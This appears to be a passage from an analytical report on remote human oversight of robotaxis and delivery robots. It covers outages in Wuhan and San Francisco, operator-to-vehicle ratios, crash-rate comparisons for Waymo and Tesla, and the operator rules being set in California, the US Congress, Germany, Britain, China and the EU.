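The largest stoppage began in Wuhan, China, at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March. At least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. More operators might not have got the cars moving, but passengers still needed someone to talk to. One man said he had spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road with lorries speeding past, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. His calls from the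 car's screen kept cutting off.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a firework display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Remote assistants can't recharge a car, so the number of tow trucks and field staff sets the limit in such an event.

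Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still stopped on the streets, one of them blocking a flooded junction. Taking cars off the road before a storm leaves staff with fewer requests and fewer cars they may have to fetch, but the company loses fares and needs some warning of the storm.

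### What reported ratios mean

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but some vehicles would have been charging, parked or in a workshop.

Waymo's fleet covered over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. Dividing that by an assumed average speed gives a rough estimate of how many vehicles were driving at any one time.

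| Assumed average speed | Vehicles driving at once | Driving vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |

These are averages over the whole week, so the ratio would be higher on a Friday evening and lower before dawn unless Waymo adjusts its staffing. The 70 include the team that handles collisions and emergency responders, so fewer may have been free to answer routine questions.

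Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, as Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports. If each vehicle needed help 3% of the time, each assistant would have been busy for 45 to 60% of a shift. At an average of 12 mph, a vehicle that needed help every four and a half miles would make about 2.7 requests an hour. Each request would then last about 40 seconds, and these figures are close to the example of 100 robots above. Six operators for 100 robots, or one for about every 17, is also within the range Cruise reported.

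Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles to one assistant is more than twice Cruise's, but the number of moving vehicles per assistant may have been only slightly higher. If Waymo's vehicles averaged 15 to 20 mph, each assistant was serving 17 to 23 moving vehicles. The comparison is uncertain because Cruise did not say whether its figure covered the whole fleet or only the vehicles on the road.

A company may keep extra staff for emergencies or for a fleet that is about to grow, so a low ratio does not show that vehicles need a lot of help. Waymo's figures still set a rough upper limit on how often its vehicles request help. Its vehicles covered about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. An assistant who spent 70% of that hour on 40-second requests would answer 63 of them, or one for every 5.4 miles. The real rate may have been much lower, but a rate close to Cruise's is also consistent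 with the published figures.

Ratios also go out of date quickly. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles by late November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Dividing that fleet by February's 70 assistants would give about 64 vehicles per assistant, but this would be wrong if Waymo had hired more assistants since February. Miles driven per assistant-hour would be a better measure for companies to publish, because parked vehicles do not inflate it. It would be even more useful if companies also published the share of requests that waited more than, say, 30 seconds.

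In drone delivery, the ratio an aviation regulator approves is the maximum number of aircraft one pilot may fly at once. A pilot with permission for 20 drones who has five in the air is working at five to one. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Waiting for help is a bigger problem for a drone than for a robotaxi, which can stand at the roadside until an assistant is free. A drone uses up its battery while it waits, so it needs to be able to land or return to base without a person's response.

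## What the safety record shows

An operator ratio shows how many robots each operator oversees, but not whether more people get hurt when each operator oversees more of them. The best test would be to run identical robots in the same places on the same tasks and choose the form of oversight at random. For example, half of a robotaxi fleet could carry safety monitors while the other half relied on remote assistants, and the halves could swap every week so that weather and traffic affected both forms of oversight equally.

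A trial comparing forms of oversight would have to be very large, because injuries are rare. Waymo's robotaxis are in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If one form of oversight halved that rate, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 73 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take its whole fleet about eight months. A trial that counted all crashes, including minor ones, could be much shorter. Tesla's driverless cars have about 12 reported crashes of any kind per million miles, so each half of the trial would need only about 4 million miles to detect a halving. But oversight that prevents minor crashes may not prevent serious injuries.

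Smaller experiments control the conditions but do not measure injuries. For example, Schippers and colleagues compared driving the same Prius from inside and remotely. On public roads, Tesla's removal of safety monitors in 2026 comes closer to the ideal test because the company and many of the cars stayed the same, but Tesla did not choose at random when or where to remove the monitors.

### Waymo and human drivers

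By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The robotaxis had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers, and about 183 that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,024.

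Waymo counts its own crashes using its reports to NHTSA and checks the most serious against police records. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

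| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
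| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Chance alone cannot explain these differences. If the estimate for human drivers is right, 183 injury crashes are consistent with a true reduction of 79 to 85%, and 3 serious crashes are consistent with a true reduction of 85 to 99%. The number of serious crashes could rise slightly, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, but even 5 would be 91% fewer than estimated for human drivers.

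The human estimate is a bigger source of doubt. It cannot account for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, a 2026 TechSpot report, describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Both rates are higher than Waymo's figures for injury crashes, so the study probably also counted some less serious crashes.

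Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, but this probably explains little of the reduction in injuries, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

Empty miles matter more when comparing individual trips. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger aboard, or 64% below the human rate. Human taxis drive empty too, so a fair comparison with them would have to account for their empty miles. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". His doubt is reasonable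 for minor crashes and for comparisons with professional drivers, but it is harder to justify when comparing injury crashes with those of the average driver.

Waymo's record reflects the combined effect of the vehicles, their remote assistants, the maps and the limits on where the cars drive. The types of crash give some indication of which matters most. Human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while Waymo had 15. The difference of 389 crashes is almost half of the total reduction. A junction crash usually develops within a few seconds, too fast for a vehicle to send an assistant a question and receive an answer, so the driving software probably accounts for most of the reduction at junctions. Assistants could still help indirectly, for instance by getting a stopped car out of the way before someone runs into it.

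### Tesla with and without safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly their first eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) cites Electrek's estimate, based on Tesla's earnings data, that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles. That is about 17.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

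With so few crashes, luck has a large effect on the rate. Statisticians usually estimate its size with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. If a fleet would have λ crashes on average over a given distance, then:

**Chance of exactly *k* crashes = λᵏ × exp(−λ) ÷ *k*!**

A count of 14 crashes is compatible with an average between 7.65 and 23.49. If the average were at the lower limit, 14 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 14 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by 0.8 million miles gives a 95% interval of 9.6 to 29.4 crashes per million miles. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the mileage. If the cars had driven a million miles, the central estimate would fall to 14 crashes per million miles.

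The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on what counts as a crash. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) gives three crash rates for human drivers. The table adds a fourth, calculated from national totals that Waymo cites.

| Human rate | Miles per crash | Tesla's early rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | About 9 times as high |
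| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | About 5 times |
| Minor collisions by typical drivers, according to Tesla | 229,000 | 4 times |
| An estimate that includes unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times |

The widely reported figure of nine times the human crash rate seems to rest on a mismatched comparison. Police record a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it involves two drivers. A robotaxi company reports only its own vehicle's involvement, so its rate should be compared with the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in crashes.

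All of those early miles had a safety monitor aboard. Electrek considered this especially damning because the monitor's job is to prevent crashes. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. The most detailed count since then comes from a blog critical of the company. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) used NHTSA's reports to count 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles up to September.

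| Service | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety monitors, to early 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (estimate) | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |
| Driverless, January to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |

The driverless rate is lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of a third. Even a clear fall would not show that monitors are useless, because Tesla had several more months to improve its software, expanded to other cities, and may have removed monitors first where its cars drove best.

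By September, crashes with a monitor aboard had risen to 19, but there is no corresponding mileage figure. In early December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving or testing. If Tesla published monthly mileage for each city, split by whether a monitor was aboard, outsiders could compare crash rates with and without monitors in the same city and month.

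The driverless crash rate seems to have fallen from about 23 per million miles to 9, although Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the cars had driven only 380,000 driverless miles by late July, and James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that they had passed a million by 3 September. Roughly speaking, 9 crashes came in the first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million. The dates of the crash and mileage figures do not match exactly, and luck could explain much of the change in the rate.

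Tesla's own claims are also hard to interpret. In July, its AI chief said the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of an equally clean record over that distance. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", since Motorhead counted about nine driverless crashes by the end of July.

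In October, Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments over 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) and estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. These figures come from an automatically written news item on the Chinese site DoNews, so they need checking against Tesla's safety report. They are also hard to reconcile with the NHTSA reports, which include a driverless crash that required hospital treatment. Motorhead mentions three injury crashes, with and without monitors, which would still be well below nine.

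If the hospital case was the only injury crash in Tesla's nearly 2 million driverless miles to September, the rate was about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.8, so Tesla's driverless cars could be injuring people less often than Waymo's or several times as often.

### Comparing one fleet with another

The word "crash" covers very different events, which is one difficulty with comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's and attributing the gap to oversight, as people often do. NHTSA's order requires companies to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes a similar mixture for Tesla's two-seat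 robotaxi, including hitting a pothole at 5 mph, being rear-ended in traffic, and a collision at 53 mph.

If 41% of Tesla's 24 driverless crashes were equally trivial, the remaining 14 would be about 7 per million miles, with an interval from 3.8 to 11.7. That range includes the human estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles, or 5 per million. A fleet that appears clearly worse than human drivers could therefore be about as safe when the lightest contacts are excluded.

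The streets a fleet drives on affect its record at least as much. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Two fleets with identical software and staff could therefore have very different records if one worked in the more dangerous city. Waymo's cars also stay on roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Operating hours matter too. Loynds reports that Tesla's driverless service in Austin now runs all night but used to stop at 11 p.m., which would have kept it off the road during some of the most dangerous hours.

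The fleets also differ in equipment and experience. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also carry laser sensors. Waymo had driven more than 100 times as many driverless miles by June as Tesla had by September. A new service may crash more often because its software is immature, and it may keep safety monitors aboard for the same reason. In that case, the fleet with more human oversight would have the worse record even if every monitor prevented crashes.

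### What crash reports record about operators

Federal crash reports include a field for the driver or operator, a field for whether the automated system was engaged, and a written account of the crash, and these can conflict. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). Motorhead found that Tesla recorded the automated system as engaged in all five and that two reports did not mark a remote operator in the operator field, so only the written accounts showed who was driving.

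Those accounts have not always been public. NHTSA lets companies withhold them as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026), and Tesla did so until May 2026. Before then, anyone sorting Tesla's reports by the operator field would have missed both remotely driven crashes in Austin. Details can also change after filing. EVXL notes that one Tesla report was revised to show that a victim had gone to hospital.

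Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and Motorhead found none in which a remote operator was driving. This fits the companies' statements that their remote assistants advise the vehicles but do not drive them. The finding does not show how often an assistant's advice led to a crash, because the vehicle would still have been driving itself in those crashes.

Crash reports also leave out several things that anyone comparing forms of oversight would need to know:

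- **Bad advice without a crash.** The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin led to no collision, but it could have been fatal with a child in the road.
- **Successful rescues.** Five crashes would be one in 1,000 if Tesla's operators had taken control 5,000 times, but one in ten if they had done so 50 times.
- **Time spent blocking traffic.** A stopped car can cause harm without touching anyone, as when robotaxis held up emergency crews during the San Francisco blackout.

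NHTSA also learns of some problems through public complaints. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition from a member of the public alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and in October the agency opened a review covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, with no crashes on file. Such complaints can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because they depend on someone filming the car and deciding to complain.

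### Robots without a crash register

NHTSA's reporting order applies to motor vehicles, so it does not cover a robot that knocks someone over on the pavement. The two bus-shelter crashes in Chicago became known because they happened in public, but two crashes cannot show which form of oversight is safer.

Workplace records have a different weakness. American employers must report a worker's death or hospitalization after a work accident, but they don't have to include how many hours the robots had run or whether anyone was supervising them. Warehouse injury totals can also mislead. A robot that brings shelves to a packer may prevent falls and collisions but cause more strained backs and wrists if the packer has to work faster. A fair comparison would count both kinds of injury per hour worked, before and after the robots arrived.

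Short trials cannot show that injuries are rare. If nobody is hurt during a trial, the true injury rate per hour could still be as high as about three divided by the trial's length in hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kim and colleagues' run on the motor production line lasted about five hours. Five hours without an injury would rule out only rates above about one injury every 1.7 hours. Showing that a robot injures people less than once per million hours would take about 3 million hours without an injury.

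Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 delivery robots, which would reach 3 million hours in about five months if each worked ten hours a day. The company could then publish injuries per million hours, with separate rates for when an operator watched or steered the robot and when it travelled alone. Operators help mostly at road crossings and obstacles, so the hours with an operator would probably look more dangerous. To correct for this, the company would have to compare similar crossings with and without help.

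Remotely driven cars are motor vehicles, but a crash count alone would not show how safe they are either. A rental company would also have to publish how far its operators drive remotely and how far its customers drive the same cars. Comparing the two crash rates would be unusually close to the ideal test, because the cars and many of the streets would be the same.

### Which causal claims have support

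The evidence is better at showing that a form of oversight can prevent or cause a crash than at showing how often it does.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's service causes fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would on the same streets | Strong | The difference is large in all five areas and survives removing the adjustment for unreported crashes |
| Waymo's driving software accounts for most of that reduction | Moderate | Many of the avoided crashes develop too fast for remote advice, but nobody has measured the service without its assistants |
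| An attentive safety monitor can prevent crashes | Strong | Simulator drivers caught almost every steering failure, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the Tempe death or made the crash less severe |
| Safety monitors lower the crash rate of a working robotaxi service | Unresolved | Tesla's rates with and without monitors overlap, and its software and cities changed too |
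| Wrong advice can make a vehicle do something dangerous | Strong, from one well-documented event | The Austin vehicle passed the school bus after a wrong answer, but nobody outside Waymo knows how often answers are wrong |
| Remote driving is more dangerous than sending someone to fetch the car | Unresolved | Five crashes show that operators make mistakes, but there is no count of successful rescues or of accidents during recovery on site |
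| One form of oversight is safer for commercial robots in general | Very weak | The fleets differ in speed, surroundings, equipment and maturity, and most have no published injury rate |

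## Operators' qualifications, location and legal duties

No company has published error or crash rates by operators' training, shift length or country. Employers have therefore written their own standards, and lawmakers are adding rules with little evidence about which ones prevent mistakes.

### Who does the work

The seven companies that sent letters to Senator Markey in early 2026 described their remote staff in uneven detail.

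| Company | Where they work | Shift, including breaks | Licence and driving record | Drug and alcohol tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours, three or four days a week | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | On application and on suspicion |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 8¼ hours | US licence, driving history check | None described, but staff declare before each shift that they are sober |
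| Motional | Nevada | Not given | Not given | On signs of impairment |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | US licence, clean record | Regular |
| Tesla | Texas, California | About 8½ hours | US licence for three years, clean record | Before starting, at random, on suspicion and after accidents |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Typically 9 hours | Valid licence, five years' clean record | On hiring, at random and on suspicion |
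| Zoox | United States | Not given | Valid licence, record check | On hiring |

May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch. Aurora's assistants work day or night shifts to cover its trucks around the clock, and must leave their desks during breaks. Answering short requests may be less tiring than watching a screen for hours, but the letters do not show whether assistants make more mistakes late in a shift. The companies could check this in their logs of assistance sessions.

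Waymo drug-tests 45% of its assistants at random every three months. If each selection is independent, an assistant has about a 9% chance of going a whole year without a test. Federal rules for truck drivers are looser, requiring a company to carry out one random drug test a year for every two drivers.

Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations, then help real vehicles on private roads and finally on public ones. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and certifies them separately for each type of request. Tesla, whose operators may have to drive, also trains them behind the wheel.

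The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification and requires retraining. May Mobility turns the event into a simulation and coaches the assistant. It dismisses those who keep making serious mistakes. Aurora promises not to punish staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Instant decertification could discourage people from admitting an error, although Waymo can also find errors in its logs.

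### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines. The other six companies base all the staff who support their American vehicles in the United States.

Waymo says it wants a mix of local and international staff to run a 24-hour service as it expands abroad, and several centres so that work can move elsewhere if one fails. The time difference also helps, since midnight in Phoenix is 3 p.m. in Manila. Lower pay is probably another attraction, though Waymo does not mention wages in its letter.

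Waymo's overseas assistants need a valid licence recognised by the Philippine authorities, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. They learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive and retrain every six months. Outside contractors run the centres under Waymo's supervision. Only staff in the United States handle collisions, contact with the police and other complex events.

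One objection to overseas staffing is that a Philippine licence does not show that someone knows American traffic law. This is a reasonable concern about school buses, because few countries outside North America require traffic in both directions to stop for them. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so that mistake is not evidence against overseas staffing, and one mistake is not enough to show that the Michigan staff are worse. Waymo could settle the question by publishing each centre's error rate for the same type of request.

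Security is a stronger objection. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that lawmakers at hearings on autonomous trucks repeatedly raised the risks of offshore assistance. Someone who took over an assistant's account could send a vehicle false answers, and the Austin event shows that a vehicle may act on them. Waymo encrypts its connections, requires a hardware key to log in, and bans personal devices from the operations floor. These measures apply in every country, but American investigators can inspect a site or question a witness more easily in Michigan than in the Philippines.

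Delay is the weakest objection, because the extra tenth of a second each way is small beside the time an assistant takes to answer.

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on 31 March to investigate how companies use remote assistants, citing the companies' differing standards on location, qualifications and delay. He accepted that assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### Which rules are in force

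The main rules differ in legal force as well as in content.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Automated cars and trucks | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Automated commercial vehicles across the United States | A bill that has passed only a House committee |
| Germany's remote-driving ordinance | Vehicles driven from a distance | In force since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial |
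| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | Passed, but much of it needs further regulations |
| Chinese transport ministry guidelines | Automated taxis, buses and lorries | Issued in December 2023 on a trial basis |
| EU Machinery Regulation | New machinery, including mobile robots | Passed, and applies from 20 January 2027 |

American federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. Aurora uses NHTSA's guidance for its published safety assessment, which covers remote assistance. Zoox, by contrast, must meet training and reporting requirements under an NHTSA exemption from some vehicle standards. The exemption expressly permits remote guidance.

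### California's line between driving and advising

California regulates remote drivers much more strictly than remote assistants. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the difference in its testing rules, *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Performs any part of the driving in real time | Gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal |
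| State permit for each person | Required | Not required |
| Driver's licence | Held for three years, with any endorsement the vehicle needs | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no injury crash at fault, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard set |
| Extra rules for heavy trucks | Limits on working hours, and a drug and alcohol testing programme | None |
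| Training | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |

The DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea because the vehicle keeps driving itself while an assistant advises it. The DMV also considered individual permits an unnecessary burden on companies whose assistants may come and go frequently.

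Remote driving therefore brings more requirements in California, even when it is used only for rare rescues. A company that copied Tesla's method there would need a permit for every operator who might take the controls, even though the car could not exceed 10 mph. Waymo's tool for moving a car onto the shoulder at 2 mph is harder to classify. The California DMV's definition of remote driving includes real-time steering and acceleration, but Waymo says its operator only prompts the car to move at a fixed steering angle.

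The testing rules set no ratio of operators to vehicles, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. Both assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from emergency crews. When a driverless truck needs a detour, they must not choose the route using only an ordinary map service such as Google Maps, which may not show whether a truck of that size can legally use a road.

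The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes stricter emergency duties for companies, which must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. During the San Francisco blackout, a city employee waited on hold for 53 minutes. To meet the 30-second limit in a similar event, a company would need many more hotline staff or a way to bring them in very quickly.

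Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations, which will reveal some of the failures they now keep private. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot move until someone collects it or drives it, on site or remotely. A vehicle that stops there but continues after receiving advice does not count. A company that relies on remote driving could therefore report more immobilisations than one that relies on assistance, even if their vehicles block traffic equally often.

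### Who answers for a mistake

A remote driver who hits a fence is in much the same legal position as a driver in the car. The remote driver may have broken a traffic law or been negligent, and employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. If a poor camera or delayed video kept the driver from seeing the fence, the main issue is the company's equipment.

With remote assistance, the vehicle is still driving itself. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026 when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The notice goes to the manufacturer even if a remote assistant's wrong answer led to the violation. The DMV can also limit a company's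 fleet size, operating area or speed. But the notice applies only while the automated system is driving, so it would not cover a violation by a remote driver.

Similarly, a 2017 Texas law makes the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. The assistant in Michigan would therefore not have counted as the operator when the vehicle illegally passed the school bus in Austin.

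If the vehicle had hit a child, the family could have argued that the assistant answered carelessly, that Waymo asked a confusing question, or that the software should not have relied on one answer. If Waymo employed the assistant, the family could have brought all three claims against Waymo. If the assistant worked overseas for a contractor, Waymo might have disputed its responsibility for the answer, and the contractor could have been harder to sue. The family could still have brought a claim over the vehicle's design or Waymo's supervision.

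Any such case would depend heavily on the company's own logs. The senator asked all seven companies about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none.

An operator who is legally responsible for a vehicle can also face criminal charges, even for a failure that the employer helped to cause. The safety monitor in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, although the NTSB listed the company's poor oversight among the causes.

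### The American bill for trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act would largely remove the distinction between driving and advising for commercial vehicles. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) explains that safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants would all need a commercial driver's licence. Federal limits on working hours would apply to safety drivers and to some remote drivers and assistants. Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers would have to be in the United States or a US territory.

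Training for a commercial licence would teach an assistant about a truck's height, weight and turning space, which would help when advising it on a way through roadworks. But much of the test covers vehicle inspection and manoeuvres that an assistant never performs. Aurora now requires only an ordinary licence, so if a commercial one became mandatory, it would have to train or replace some of its staff. It has already retrained some of its commercially licensed truck drivers as assistants.

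The working-hours limits could affect Aurora's 12-hour shifts. Truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. If all of an assistant's time at the desk counted as driving, Aurora would have to give at least an hour of breaks in each shift or shorten the shifts.

The location requirement would require less change from the American truck companies, because some already meet it. Interiano told the senator that all of Aurora's assistants are in the United States. Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks from Houston, has also committed to using assistants based there, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. The requirement would probably not affect Waymo's Philippine centres, because federal law generally uses "commercial motor vehicle" for heavier trucks and larger passenger vehicles, not ordinary taxis.

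The bill would also require a human operator aboard any automated commercial vehicle carrying children or hazardous materials that need warning placards, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. That would rule out driverless school buses and fuel tankers, no matter how good their remote support is.

None of this is law. The committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from the office of Congressman Vince Fong. Davis (2026), who works for a campaign group that opposes the bill, writes in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never debated it and is unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January. The bill lapses if it has not passed by then, but it may return in another form. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, has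 said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany's ordinance, a five-year trial, lets companies drive cars remotely on public roads with nobody aboard, but only in areas that the authorities have approved. The remote driver has the same duties as an ordinary driver, and the vehicle's registered keeper is also liable for injuries it causes. A rental company, for example, can deliver empty cars within an approved area, but it needs further approval to expand beyond it and cannot be sure that the rules will continue after the trial.

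A separate German law from 2021 covers vehicles that drive themselves. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, so the job resembles remote assistance, but the vehicle may not legally run without someone responsible for responding.

Britain's Act places responsibility mainly on companies. One company must answer for how the vehicle drives itself, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys in which nobody aboard is responsible for the vehicle. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilot services earlier. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured person would not have to prove whether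 the software or an assistant made the mistake.

The Act does not settle the rules for remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to license companies that drive vehicles from beyond line of sight, and to ban remote driving from abroad. It also advised against prosecuting remote drivers for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

China's guidelines allow a fully autonomous taxi to run without a safety monitor aboard if the city government agrees, but the company must have at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. A fleet of 100 robotaxis would need 34 operators on duty, compared with six in the earlier example of 100 robots that each request help three times an hour. A fleet of 1,000 would need 334 instead of 41, so the company would lose almost all the savings from sharing operators across a large fleet.

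A fixed ratio provides spare staff for emergencies. In the earlier example, six operators needed about ten minutes to clear 40 simultaneous requests, because routine requests already took up more than half their time. At 40 seconds a request, 34 operators could clear them in under two minutes. But the ratio stays the same as vehicles improve, and more operators may not help if the vehicles' own system has failed, as seems to have happened in Wuhan. A limit on how long requests may wait would address the delay directly and let companies decide how many people they need to meet it.

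### Machines off the road

The EU Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, including warnings of dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

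From 20 January 2027, manufacturers will therefore be unable to sell new mobile warehouse robots in the EU that have no link to a supervisor. This makes full autonomy difficult even on a private site where the robot could safely handle its own failures. The regulation sets no ratio of operators to robots, so one person could supervise a whole warehouse if the alerts were good enough. The requirement does not apply to robot arms bolted to the floor, but would presumably apply to humanoids that walk around a factory by themselves.

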